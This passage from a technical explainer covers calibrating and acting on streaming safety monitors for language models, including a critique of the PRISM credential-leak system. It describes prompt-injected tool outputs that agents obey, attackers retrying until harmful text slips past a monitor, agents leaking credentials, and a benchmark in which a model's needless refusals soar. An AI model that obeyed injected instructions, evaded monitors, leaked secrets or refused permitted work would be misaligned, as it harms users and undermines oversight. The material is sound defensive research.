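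The argument holds for any distribution of scores and any dependence between tokens, provided the responses are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Responses drawn at random from the same traffic meet this condition.

The general method can control other losses besides false alarms, such as the share of a harmful passage released before the alarm, but the loss must never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. The total cost in the example above breaks this rule, because a stricter threshold saves money on harmful text but loses money on acceptable text. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail almost completely, with an expected loss close to the maximum. They fix this by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, though this sacrifices a lot of power unless the loss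 rarely rises.

Two later papers relax the condition. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) considers a fixed list of candidate thresholds and adds an excess term to the target, so a longer list requires more calibration data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) attributes the original guarantee to stability, meaning that adding one response hardly changes the outcome. It shows that a stable procedure can control risk even if the loss sometimes rises.

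### An average guarantee or a confident one

The 5 per cent in this guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A threshold set from 99 responses has a 44 per cent chance of an actual false-alarm rate above 5 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance of one above about 9 per cent. The average may therefore offer little reassurance to an operator who calibrates once and then serves millions of users.

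A stricter version limits the chance of an unlucky calibration set. If the operator wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at most 5 per cent, the number of flagged calibration responses must satisfy

$$P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n,\,0.05)\le k\bigr)\le 0.05$$

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer false alarms in $n$ responses if the true rate were 5 per cent. For 99 responses, it is 3.9 per cent when $k$ is 1 and 12.2 per cent when $k$ is 2. The threshold can therefore flag at most one calibration response instead of four, so it will miss more harmful text. Sadhuka and colleagues use this rule, and Gao uses an equivalent one. Schirmer and colleagues get the same kind of guarantee from a more general bound.

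Both guarantees also need a minimum number of acceptable responses, shown in the table. With fewer, no finite threshold satisfies them, so the monitor can never raise an alarm.

| Target false-alarm rate per response | Minimum for the average guarantee | Minimum for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With the minimum number of calibration responses, the threshold equals the highest score in the set, so a single response with an unusually high score can make the monitor nearly useless. In practice, an operator needs several times that many responses.

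Public services usually need the settings in the lower rows of the table. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Out of 10,000 responses, the monitor will correctly stop 9 and wrongly stop about 500, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

### Sequential tests

The methods so far look only at the highest score, so they ignore the order in which scores arrive. Sadhuka and colleagues instead use the whole sequence. Their method, called e-valuator, compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one:

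$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\dots,S_t)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of score sequences in failed runs and $p_1$ the distribution in successful ones. The ratio starts at 1. If the scores at three steps are 3, 2 and 4 times as likely in failed runs as in successful ones, given the steps before them, the ratio rises to $3 \times 2 \times 4 = 24$.

In successful runs, the ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step, so it is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that behaves like the gambler's money in the betting argument for e-CUSUM. If the operator knew both distributions exactly, they could use Ville's inequality to set a threshold of 20 for a 5 per cent false-alarm target, without calibration. In failed runs, the ratio's logarithm also grows faster on average than that of any other e-process.

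In reality the operator has to estimate the ratio. E-valuator trains a small classifier for each step to predict the probability of success $\hat g_t$ from the scores so far, then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat M_t = \frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\times\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the overall share of successful runs. If 60 per cent of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20 per cent chance, the ratio is 4 × 1.5, or 6. It reaches 20 once the estimated chance of success falls below 7 per cent.

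Estimation errors invalidate Ville's guarantee, so the main version of e-valuator doesn't use the threshold of 20. It records the highest ratio in each successful calibration run and uses these values to set a threshold at a chosen confidence level, such as 95 per cent, as for a raw score. Sadhuka and colleagues compared this version with simpler rules on six datasets. The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, for a false-alarm target of 40 per cent per run.

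| Rule | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the verifier's score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a randomised form of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator caught more failures than the only other rule that met the target, a calibrated threshold on the raw score. The comparison somewhat overstates E-valuator's advantage, because the calibrated threshold had a false-alarm rate of only 12 per cent when the target allowed 40 per cent. That may be because the verifier gives only a few distinct scores, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. A target of 40 per cent is also far too loose for most products.

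Early stopping saved only a modest number of tokens on the MATH problems. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 57 per cent of them without early stopping. With e-valuator, it solved 49 per cent and used 84 per cent of the tokens. Skipping 16 per cent of the problems at random would have saved about as many tokens and left an accuracy of 48 per cent. The best result, on another dataset, kept 90 per cent of the original accuracy while using 80 per cent of the tokens.

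### A simple threshold against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether e-valuator's added complexity helps by giving four monitors the same verifier scores. Two monitors applied a fixed threshold, one with the average guarantee and the other with the high-confidence guarantee. The other two were versions of e-valuator, one with Ville's threshold and one with a calibrated threshold.

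On MATH, the verifier scored each step of solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90 per cent of the problems, and by the much weaker Mistral-7B. All the monitors stayed within their false-alarm targets except e-valuator with Ville's threshold, which exceeded targets of 5 and 10 per cent on Mistral. That version also had the highest power at low targets, partly because it raised more false alarms than the targets permitted. The high-confidence threshold had about the same power as the calibrated e-valuator and less than the threshold with the average guarantee.

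The fixed thresholds raised the alarm much sooner, on average about halfway through the solution. A single bad step is enough to cross a fixed threshold, while a sequential test may require several. But Schirmer and colleagues note that the e-valuators caught more of the wrong solutions, so some of their extra delay may come from difficult cases that the fixed thresholds missed.

The tests on harmful text used two datasets. On FineHarm, the signal was the streaming content monitor's score at each token, and the fixed thresholds had the highest power, close to 100 per cent. In Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, and the guard model Llama Guard scored the conversation after each turn. The calibrated e-valuator had the highest power on these conversations, but its power stayed below 80 per cent. False alarms stayed within the target on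 both datasets, and the fixed thresholds were again faster.

The choice of signal matters more than the choice of statistical test. The streaming content monitor was trained on FineHarm, while Llama Guard had no special training for unfinished conversations. On MATH, replacing the verifier with log-probabilities also reduced statistical power far more than switching between the four monitors did. For most operators, a fixed threshold is the sensible starting point because it needs no separate classifier for each step.

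A fixed threshold can also be set to limit missed detections instead of false alarms. The operator calibrates on unacceptable responses and picks the highest threshold that misses few enough of them. When Schirmer and colleagues did this on MATH, missed detections stayed within the limit, but false alarms were frequent, particularly for Claude. One threshold can't guarantee limits on both rates, and if the signal is weak, no threshold will make both low.

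### Good ranking, poor alarms

Researchers usually report how well a score ranks responses, but a score can rank well and still miss every harmful response when the threshold is set to keep false alarms low. For example, a monitor that gives 6 per cent of acceptable responses a higher score than any harmful response, and ranks everything else correctly, has an AUROC of 0.94. Yet at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent it catches no harmful responses, because any threshold low enough to catch one would also flag that 6 per cent.

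Gao measured this problem on four tasks, using monitors that combine visible text with hidden states. The first task was to recognise high-stakes requests, and the second was to predict whether a model would refuse a request. The third used AgentDojo, a test in which tools return text with hidden malicious instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. The fourth was to predict failed runs in ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent operates business software in a browser. Gao fixed each threshold in advance with 95 per cent confidence.

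| Task | AUROC | False alarms and power, 5% target | False alarms and power, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 0.7% and 64% | 2.3% and 74% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 2.4% and 72% | 9.1% and 78% |
| Malicious instructions | 0.799 | 0% and 3% | 20% and 58% |
| Browser tasks | 0.871 | No threshold possible | No threshold possible |

The causes differ between the rows. For high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 acceptable calibration examples, so the 5 per cent threshold had to equal the highest score among them, and the actual false-alarm rate was far below the target. More calibration data would probably have allowed a lower threshold and more power. Browser tasks had only 23 acceptable calibration examples, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10 per cent target, so the monitor could not raise any alarms, true or false.

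On AgentDojo, a monitor that averages hidden states over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, yet at the 5 per cent target it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the malicious instructions. These figures exaggerate the contrast because the AUROC ranks single attempts, while each case contains up to ten attempts and counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt crosses the threshold. The choice of unit can matter considerably, although the counts here are small. At the same target, a monitor that used only visible text caught 5 of 14 cases with one attempt per case, compared with 2 of 38 with up to ten.

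Training a monitor for the range of false-alarm rates that the operator can tolerate may help. On the refusal task, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only at false-alarm rates below 10 per cent. Its overall AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its power at the 10 per cent target rose from 78 to 81 per cent, with fewer false alarms. The same method with a 5 per cent target reduced power from 72 to 57 per cent, so the gain isn't reliable.

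### When the guarantee fails

The AgentDojo results also show that a threshold can exceed its false-alarm target when live data differ from the calibration set. For the monitor that used only hidden states, the threshold for the 10 per cent target flagged 4 of 100 acceptable calibration cases but 14 of 75 acceptable test cases. Gao calculates that if both sets came from the same source, so many flags would occur by chance only 0.17 per cent of the time. A likely reason for the difference is that the two sets contained different user tasks.

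False-alarm rates were closer to the target in *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where almost every test task also appeared in the training data. PrefixGuard uses a recurrent network to predict at each step whether an agent's run will fail. The researchers recorded the highest score in each successful calibration run and aimed for false alarms in 10 per cent of successful runs, with the average guarantee. Test rates were 7 to 9 per cent on WebArena, a set of browser tasks, and 11 to 13 per cent on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. With 718 successful runs in both the calibration and test sets of τ²-Bench, chance alone could explain most of that excess. Average power ranged from 56 to 93 per cent across four benchmarks. These figures don't show what would happen with new tasks or new agents.

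An operator can put a limit on the damage. The total variation distance $d$ between two sources of text is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. "The highest score exceeds the threshold" is one such event, so if live responses are independent of the calibration set, the average false-alarm rate is at most

$$0.05 + d$$

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound that lets each calibration response come from a different source, but the bound adds up the distances for all the responses. With 99 responses at a distance of 0.01 each, it allows a rate above 100 per cent, while the simpler bound gives 6 per cent.

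When only the mix of prompts has changed, weighting the calibration set can restore the guarantee. Suppose 20 of 99 acceptable calibration responses involve code, but code now makes up about 60 per cent of acceptable traffic. Each code response then gets a weight of about 3, and each other response about 0.5. For a new code response, the total weight is 20 × 3 + 79 × 0.5 + 3, or 102.5, and 5 per cent of that is 5.1. Subtracting the new response's weight of 3 leaves 2.1, so the threshold may flag up to four non-code calibration responses but none that involve code.

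Without weighting, a guarantee for traffic as a whole can hide a high false-alarm rate for one group. At the 5 per cent target on AgentDojo, the text-only monitor raised two false alarms, both in tasks that used the messaging service Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 14 per cent on those tasks and under 3 per cent overall.

Weighting by prompt doesn't help when the model or its settings change, because the same prompt then leads to different responses. A new model can have a different normal level of entropy, as the refusal experiments showed. Changing the sampling temperature changes average surprisal, even if the interface always reports log-probabilities for temperature 1. In the Australian example, average surprisal is 0.13 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.33 at 1 and 0.65 at 2, because the sampler draws "Sydney" more often at higher temperatures. A threshold on surprisal would have to change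 with the temperature.

Numerical precision can have a similar effect. When Ettifouri and colleagues compressed a model from 16 to 4 bits per parameter, its average answer length fell from 1,174 to 997 tokens, which changes how many tokens could trigger a false alarm. The operator should recalibrate after any change to the model, the sampler or the compression.

Between recalibrations, operators can use the overall alarm rate to detect excess false alarms without labelling responses. Suppose the target false-alarm rate is 1 per cent and the operator knows that at most 0.1 per cent of responses are harmful. If the monitor starts to flag 3 per cent of responses, it must be flagging at least 2.9 per cent of acceptable ones. New calibration data should come from a random sample of all traffic, because a sample of alarms would leave out acceptable responses with low scores. Operators also need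 to let some flagged responses finish, hidden from users, to find out whether they would have been acceptable.

Thresholds are hardest to set for users who adapt, because their behaviour depends on the threshold. Someone whose harmless request was blocked may rephrase it until it passes, and an attacker can do the same with a harmful one. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful responses and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, at least one gets through 65 per cent of the time. Attackers who learn from each refusal can do better, and calibration on past traffic gives no upper bound on their success rate.

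## Passing, sanitising or halting text as it streams

When a risk score crosses a threshold, the monitor's options depend on how far the text has got on its way to the user. At 50 tokens a second, the model starts a new token every 20 milliseconds. Once the model adds a token to the text, the server either sends it to the user immediately or holds it in a buffer first.

| Position of the token | Actions still possible |
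|---|---|
| Distribution computed, no token drawn | Exclude tokens from the draw, steer the model, halt |
| Token drawn but not yet added to the text | Discard it and draw again, halt |
| Token added to the text and waiting in a buffer | Mask or redact it, go back to an earlier point, steer what follows, halt |
| Token sent to the user | Steer what follows, halt |

The signals also arrive at different times. Entropy is available before a token is sampled, and log-probability right after. A hidden-state score for that token comes one step later, because the model has to process the token first, and a guard model's result usually takes even longer. Without a buffer, these slower monitors can only affect the text that follows.

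Once text leaves the server, the operator no longer controls every copy of it. An app can remove a sentence from the screen, but the user may already have read or saved it.

### Holding text in a buffer

A buffer holds text back until the monitor has checked it. Suppose a buffer collects 200 tokens and releases them together if they pass. If the model generates 50 tokens a second, the first text appears after 4 seconds, plus the time for the check. A 600-token answer arrives in three blocks, at about 4, 8 and 12 seconds. A 100-token answer appears after about 2 seconds, when the model finishes.

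When text is released in blocks, the user can see the start of unwanted text before the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor needs 20 tokens after the onset to raise an alarm, this happens whenever the onset falls in the last 20 tokens of a block. With 200-token blocks and evenly spread onsets, that is one time in ten.

A sliding buffer avoids the gap by holding back the newest tokens and releasing the oldest one whenever another arrives. It needs to hold only 20 tokens to cover the same detection delay, which adds 0.4 seconds of latency. Repetition loops need a much longer buffer, since counting repeated phrases took a median of 156 to 187 tokens to detect them in the experiment by De Negri and colleagues.

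The checks also take time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this delay by checking each sentence while the model writes the next one into the buffer. For each check, a guard model with 4 billion parameters reads the user's request and the whole response so far. The user sees a sentence only after it passes.

Yu and colleagues estimated the added delay by replaying stored responses, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces. One check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds per response. If the model keeps writing during checks, only the last check adds delay, as long as each piece takes longer to write than to check. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes each piece faster than the guard can check it, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. The user also waits for the first piece to be written, which takes 0.2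 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5 per cent of unsafe responses within their first two sentences, and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 69.6 per cent. SentGuard also flagged 7.41 per cent of safe responses at some point, compared with 9.3 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream. SentGuard's rate on its worst test set was 15.2 per cent. Its lead in catching unsafe responses is partly due to StreamSafe, the researchers' own dataset, which also supplied SentGuard's training data. On the other four test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.7 per cent of unsafe responses within two sentences and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 77.8 per cent.

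The 90.5 per cent figure counts sentences from the start of the response, not from the point where harmful content begins. If the first sentence is harmful and the guard reacts only at the second, the user has already seen the first. On StreamSafe, Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard flagged 55 per cent of unsafe responses at the first sentence and 90 per cent by the second.

### How current products check streams

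NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language models, processes a stream in chunks. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the default chunk is 200 tokens. Each check also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so that the checker can read a sentence that crosses the boundary. By default, the user receives each chunk before the toolkit checks it. If the chunk fails, the toolkit sends a JSON error and ends the stream, but the user keeps the text already sent, including the failed chunk.

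According to NVIDIA's description, the default mode still waits for a chunk to fill before releasing it. At 50 tokens a second, the user waits 4 seconds for text that the toolkit hasn't yet checked. Checking the chunk before release adds little delay in this design, only the time the check takes.

Even when the toolkit checks text before releasing it, the 50-token overlap doesn't fully prevent leaks of text that spans two chunks. If a password occupies tokens 196 to 205, the second check covers all of it, but the user already has the first half.

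Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services check text before releasing it by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models. The synchronous mode buffers one or more chunks until the scan finishes. The asynchronous mode sends text immediately and scans it in the background, so users may see harmful text before the scan catches it. Bedrock doesn't offer masking in asynchronous mode.

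Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service has a similar Asynchronous Filter. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the filter's warning can arrive up to about 1,000 characters after the offending text. At roughly four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or 5 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Microsoft recommends the buffered default for applications that cannot remove text after displaying it.

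### Masking and redaction

Masking replaces a token with a symbol before the text reaches the user. The original token usually stays in the model's context, so the model continues from it and may repeat it later.

Masking one token often hides too little. Suppose the password "tR7mQ2xK9p" consists of five two-character tokens and the monitor masks only "Q2". The user sees `tR7m**xK9p`, which leaves 62², or 3,844, possible passwords. A program can try them all quickly unless the login system limits attempts. If the monitor masks everything from "Q2" onwards, about 57 billion possibilities remain.

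The operator can also put the mask into the model's copy. That copy then has a gap where the password was, but the password is still in the model's instructions, so the model may write it out again. The conversation history raises the same issue at the next turn. The model receives the masked text if the app sends back what is on the user's screen, or the original if the server keeps its own history.

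Redaction removes a whole span, such as a phone number or a password, so it works only if the complete span is still in the buffer when the monitor detects it. An example in OneTrust's developer documentation replaces a 12-character phone number with 12 asterisks, which reveals the number's length, whereas a fixed label such as "[phone number]" would hide it.

Redaction, like masking, normally leaves the original text visible to the model. It can miss a secret in an unexpected form, such as a password written backwards at the user's request. It is also a poor way to fix false statements, because the rest of the answer may still depend on the removed words.

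### Drawing again and going back

Resampling discards the latest token and draws another from the same distribution. The new token replaces the discarded one in the model's context, so nothing in the text shows the repair.

Drawing a token again often gives the same result when the model is copying a secret. If the next token of a password has a probability of 0.9, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten independent draws will all produce it. At temperature 0, every draw produces it. The software can exclude the token, but the model may then spell the same password with different tokens, such as "t" and "R" instead of "tR". If the text already contains "The password is", most other continuations will be invented passwords.

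Going back several tokens can remove that introduction as well. The software deletes the tokens and their stored calculations, then restarts generation from the shortened text. If some of the deleted tokens have already reached the user, the new continuation won't follow from the text on the screen, so the system should delete only tokens that are still in the buffer.

The system also has to go back past the point where the problem began. The alarm may not locate that point, although CUSUM's last reset gives an estimate. Even then, the model may make the same mistake again from the same prompt. In the mathematics experiment by Ettifouri and colleagues, backtracking brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy.

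Retrying also gives harmful text more chances to pass. Suppose 90 per cent of the continuations from some point are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. If the system halts at the first alarm, it releases harmful text in 9 per cent of cases. If it retries until a continuation passes, it releases harmful text in 47 per cent of cases, because each attempt has a 9 per cent chance of producing a harmful continuation that passes and a 10 per cent chance of producing a harmless one. Limiting the number of retries reduces this risk.

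### Steering the continuation

Steering changes the model's internal state as it generates text, without editing what is already written. TRACE, which estimates cumulative hazard, also includes a steering method. At each token, it matches the hidden state to the nearest of 800 learned patterns. If harmful responses contain that pattern more often than average, TRACE rotates the hidden state towards the average for a nearby harmless pattern. It does this even if the cumulative risk hasn't crossed a threshold.

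Garg and colleagues compared TRACE with other interventions. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B on WildGuard prompts. They measured attack success on prompts that originally produced harmful answers, and refusals on those that produced safe ones.

| Intervention | Attack success | Refusals on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 24.8% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 28.9% | 32.6% |
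| Steering towards refusal on selected prompts | 27.8% | 49.0% |
| Steering towards refusal on every prompt | 0% | 96.5% |
| TRACE | 30.6% | 25.4% |

TRACE stopped slightly fewer attacks than the safety reminder but hardly changed the refusal rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, both methods reduced attack success only from 85 to 59 per cent. Steering can also damage the writing. In three of the six combinations of model and dataset, TRACE missed one of four limits on repetition and other aspects of quality.

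Everything the model wrote before the steering took effect stays in its context. If that includes half a recipe for poison, the user has that half too, and a harmless continuation doesn't remove it.

### Ways to halt

The simplest way to halt is to cut off the stream without explanation. The user can't tell this from a network fault and may ask the model to continue. If the partial answer is still in the conversation history, the model may resume where it stopped.

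A silent cut-off can be dangerous when another program reads the output. If the model is writing `delete /home/anna/old` and the stream stops after `delete /home/anna`, the shortened command would delete far more than the full one. The receiving program should therefore run a command only after it receives a signal that the command is complete. An explicit error, such as the one NeMo Guardrails sends, also lets the program detect that the output was cut short.

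A refusal message makes the interruption clear to the user. The operator can store it in the conversation history in place of the partial answer, which keeps that answer out of the model's context at the next turn. However, an immediate refusal after visible text shows an attacker roughly which words triggered it. A buffer makes those words harder to identify.

The monitor can also hold the text while a stronger checker reviews it. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-tier system of this kind. A small network uses the writing model's hidden states to score all text, and only flagged text goes to YuFeng-XGuard, a separate guard model that reasons before giving a verdict.

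In a test on jailbreak prompts and the responses to them, the second tier raised F1 from 95.16 to 96.72 out of 100. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 95.16 to 98.33 per cent, while recall stayed at 95.16 per cent. Recall can't rise because the second tier never sees harmful text that the first one misses. The test was probably small, since the published percentages fit 62 harmful items, of which PGuard caught 59, with false alarms falling from three to one.

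The second tier adds little computation if the first flags few responses. On responses from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, PGuard flagged 0.215 per cent, and the system blocked 0.056 per cent after review. Lin and colleagues calculate that this avoids about 99.8 per cent of the calls needed to review every response. But in their tests on harmless conversations from WildChat, versions of PGuard on smaller models flagged 4.4 to 5.4 per cent of responses, which would give the second tier at least 20 times as many to review.

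The buffer also has to cover the time the second check takes. PGuard can save computation by producing a score only every ten tokens, so an alarm may come up to nine tokens late. If the second check takes half a second, the model writes another 25 tokens in that time. The buffer would have to hold 34 tokens on top of the first monitor's detection delay, unless the model pauses during the check.

### Serving part of an answer

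A halted answer can still be useful if the text before the stopping point is correct. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) defines measures for serving such partial answers. Its monitor uses the model's attention and token probabilities, halts the output when a false statement becomes likely, and gives the user only the text before that point.

For answer $i$, let $T_i$ be its full length, $n_i$ the number of tokens served and $h_i$ the number of served tokens that are false. Over $N$ answers, the measures are

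$$\text{token coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{n_i}{T_i}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i h_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_i/T_i}$$

Token coverage is the average share of an answer that the user receives, and the share of tokens saved is one minus token coverage. Coverage is the share of answers that users receive in full. Selective risk is the share of the served text that is false, with every answer counting equally regardless of length.

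Suppose one answer has 10 tokens, one of them false, and the monitor serves all of it. Another has 20 tokens, four of them false, and the monitor stops it after the first five, which are all correct. Coverage is 50 per cent and token coverage is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 62.5 per cent, so 37.5 per cent counts as saved. Selective risk is 0.1/1.25, or 8 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if the user had received both answers in full. The monitor withheld half of the 30 tokens, which is more than 37.5 per cent because the answer it shortened was the longer one.

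A stricter threshold usually lowers both token coverage and selective risk. When Llama-2-13B answered questions from supplied passages, LEMON reduced the share of false text by more than 43 per cent at a token coverage of 90 per cent. At that coverage, 73 per cent of answers were complete, so users received about 63 per cent of each shortened answer on average.

That example is one of LEMON's best. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also averaged selective risk over all levels of token coverage. For the Llama example, this average was 1.7 per cent with LEMON and 7.1 per cent with a monitor that used only token probabilities. For summaries by Mistral-Nemo, the figures were 6.1 and 6.4 per cent. The means across all 18 combinations of model and task were 8.9 and 12.3 per cent.

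These measures count false tokens, so they don't show whether the remaining text makes sense. If the full answer is "This medicine is safe for children over twelve" and the monitor stops after "children", every served token was correct in the full sentence, but the user receives dangerous advice. Releasing only complete sentences would prevent this error, although a halt could still cut off a qualification in the next sentence.

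## PRISM: a complete pass, sanitise and halt system under test

PRISM combines the steps described so far in one system, which scores every token and then passes it, masks it or halts generation. Tapwal and colleagues published it in May 2026 as a way to stop teams of AI agents from leaking passwords and other credentials. They report that it prevented every leak on a benchmark of 2,000 tasks, but several of their figures contradict each other, so its real performance is uncertain.

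### How secrets spread between agents

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to open files or query a database. If an agent opens a configuration file to find a bug, any password in the file enters its context, even though nobody asked for the password. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports security issues in 520 skills, which are add-on packages for agents. Debug logging accounted for 73.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities, because agent software feeds a program's printed output back to the model.

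When several agents share a context, each one that reads the secret may repeat it. Suppose the secret appears at agent $i$ of $K$, and each later agent has at least a probability $\delta$ of repeating it. Tapwal and colleagues calculate that the chance of at least one repetition is

$$P_{\text{leak}} \ge 1-(1-\delta)^{K-i}$$

With three later agents and a 10 per cent chance for each, the formula gives 27 per cent. It treats the agents as independent, which Tapwal and colleagues call conservative because one repetition makes the next more likely. But if each agent's overall chance stays the same, the chance of at least one repetition falls when repetitions tend to occur together. If the three agents always behaved alike, it would be 10 per cent.

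The formula also counts a leak by any later agent, whereas the PRISM benchmark counts only secrets in the last agent's output. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested five models on 1,000 scenarios and looked for private data that the task didn't require. Such data appeared in the final output of 43.2 per cent of single-agent runs and 27.2 per cent of two-agent runs, but it appeared in messages between the agents in 68.8 per cent of the two-agent runs. In a smaller test, masking the data in messages and shared memory reduced internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent and task completion from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent.

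The connections between agents also affect leakage. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) had one agent try to extract personal data from another's memory. It obtained the most when all agents could communicate directly, and the least when they formed a chain or a tree. Most leaks came in the first few rounds. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) studied agents cooperating without an attacker. The overall leak rate was 61 to 63 per cent in every layout, but disclosure to the agents added in larger layouts ranged from 0 to 52 per cent.

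The agents in the PRISM benchmark work one after another, but each reads everything the earlier agents wrote. They therefore have less protection than a true chain, in which each agent would read only what the agent before it wrote.

### The risk score

The benchmark uses four small open models. Llama 3.1 8B plans the task, Gemma 2 9B looks up information, Qwen 2.5 7B writes code, and Mistral 7B carries out the work and writes the final answer. A separate PRISM monitor filters each model's output before it enters the shared context.

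The monitor computes 16 features at each token and combines them in a logistic score:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}_t+b)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_t$ holds the features, $\mathbf{w}$ their weights and $b$ a constant, −2.195. Nine features have a nonzero weight.

| Feature | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Text matches the format of an identifier | Text | 0.883 |
| Concentration of the next-token distribution | Probabilities | 0.778 |
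| Low entropy | Probabilities | 0.554 |
| Agent has used an external tool | Agent's actions | 0.274 |
| Total probability of credential-like tokens | Probabilities | 0.237 |
| Token repeats a recent one | Text | 0.210 |
| Share of steps at which risk rose | Earlier scores | 0.188 |
| Text matches a credential format or keyword | Text | 0.158 |
| Density of credential-related words | Text | −0.072 |

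Because training rescales each feature to an average of zero, a token with average features gets a score of 0.10. If the three features with the largest weights are each one standard deviation above average, the score is 0.51. If tool use and repetition are also that high, the score is 0.62. The three probability features alone would raise the score only to 0.35.

PRISM passes a token if the score is below 0.30. From 0.30 up to 0.60, it replaces the token with a fixed placeholder. At 0.60 or above, it writes a redaction notice and stops the agent's output. PRISM also searches the finished text for eight-character pieces of registered secrets, which it stores as hashes (coded values that don't reveal the original text).

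The paper's definition of its "low entropy" feature is ambiguous. The formula given is normalised entropy, which with a positive weight would give uncertain text a higher risk score. But the feature's name and the rest of the paper imply that the program reverses the value.

The other seven features have a weight of zero. They are two measures of the hidden state, three measures of where the model directs its attention, the overlap with source text, and long runs of digits. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the zeros as evidence that these features are uninformative. But they used logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without normally making them exactly zero. These features probably had the same value throughout the training data, in which case training couldn't show whether they help. This matters most for overlap with source text, which would be direct evidence of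 copying.

### Training and thresholds

Tapwal and colleagues ran the agents on 195 tasks in a simulated healthcare company and labelled each output by whether it contained a secret. They used 136 tasks to fit the weights and 59 to test them. The test produced no false alarms and one missed leak, and the reported accuracy was 95.7 per cent.

One error in 59 tasks would give an accuracy of 98.3 per cent, but the reported accuracy matches one error in 23. On the training tasks, the detector reportedly caught 90 per cent of leaks with no false alarms, and its accuracy was 96.1 per cent. Two missed leaks in 51 tasks would produce these results, but no whole number of errors in 136 tasks would. The detector may therefore have learned its weights from far fewer examples than the paper states.

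The results for other random splits are also inconsistent. Recall reached 100 per cent on at least one split, and the paper reports no false alarms on any split. The split with full recall should therefore have an F1 of 1, but the highest reported F1 is 0.947.

Tapwal and colleagues chose the thresholds by searching on the training data, but they searched only between 0.25 and 0.35 for masking and between 0.55 and 0.65 for halting. They justify these ranges by the distribution of scores on the 2,000 evaluation tasks, so the choice wasn't fully independent of the test. They also argue that performance is stable for halting thresholds from 0.35 to 0.55, which excludes the 0.60 they use.

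### The benchmark results

The evaluation simulated an online-payment company with 40 secrets, none of which appeared in training. The 2,000 tasks covered 13 categories, including requests to inspect settings and attempts to impersonate someone with authority. Without a defence, at least one complete secret leaked in 71.2 per cent of tasks. The rate was 70.4 per cent for requests with little or no adversarial pressure and 73.5 per cent for explicit attempts to extract credentials, so most of the leakage didn't depend on a determined attacker.

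Newer models also leak credentials. *CredLeakBench* (2026) found leaks from every model it tested. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 31.2 per cent of cases when told what to do and in 1.8 per cent when it acted more autonomously, but its rate of needless refusals rose from 6.6 to 88.3 per cent.

Tapwal and colleagues compared PRISM with eight other defences. Presidio is Microsoft's tool for finding personal data, while TruffleHog and detect-secrets scan for credentials. The span tagger is a trained model that labels sensitive passages. The table gives the published leak rates, recall and shares of tasks modified, and the fall in leak rate calculated from them.

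| Defence | Tasks that leak | Fall in leak rate | Reported recall | Tasks modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – | – | 0% |
| Presidio | 65.8% | 5.4 points | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| TruffleHog | 64.2% | 7.0 points | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| Fixed patterns | 63.1% | 8.1 points | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Language model as judge | 63.1% | 8.1 points | 8.1% | 1.4% |
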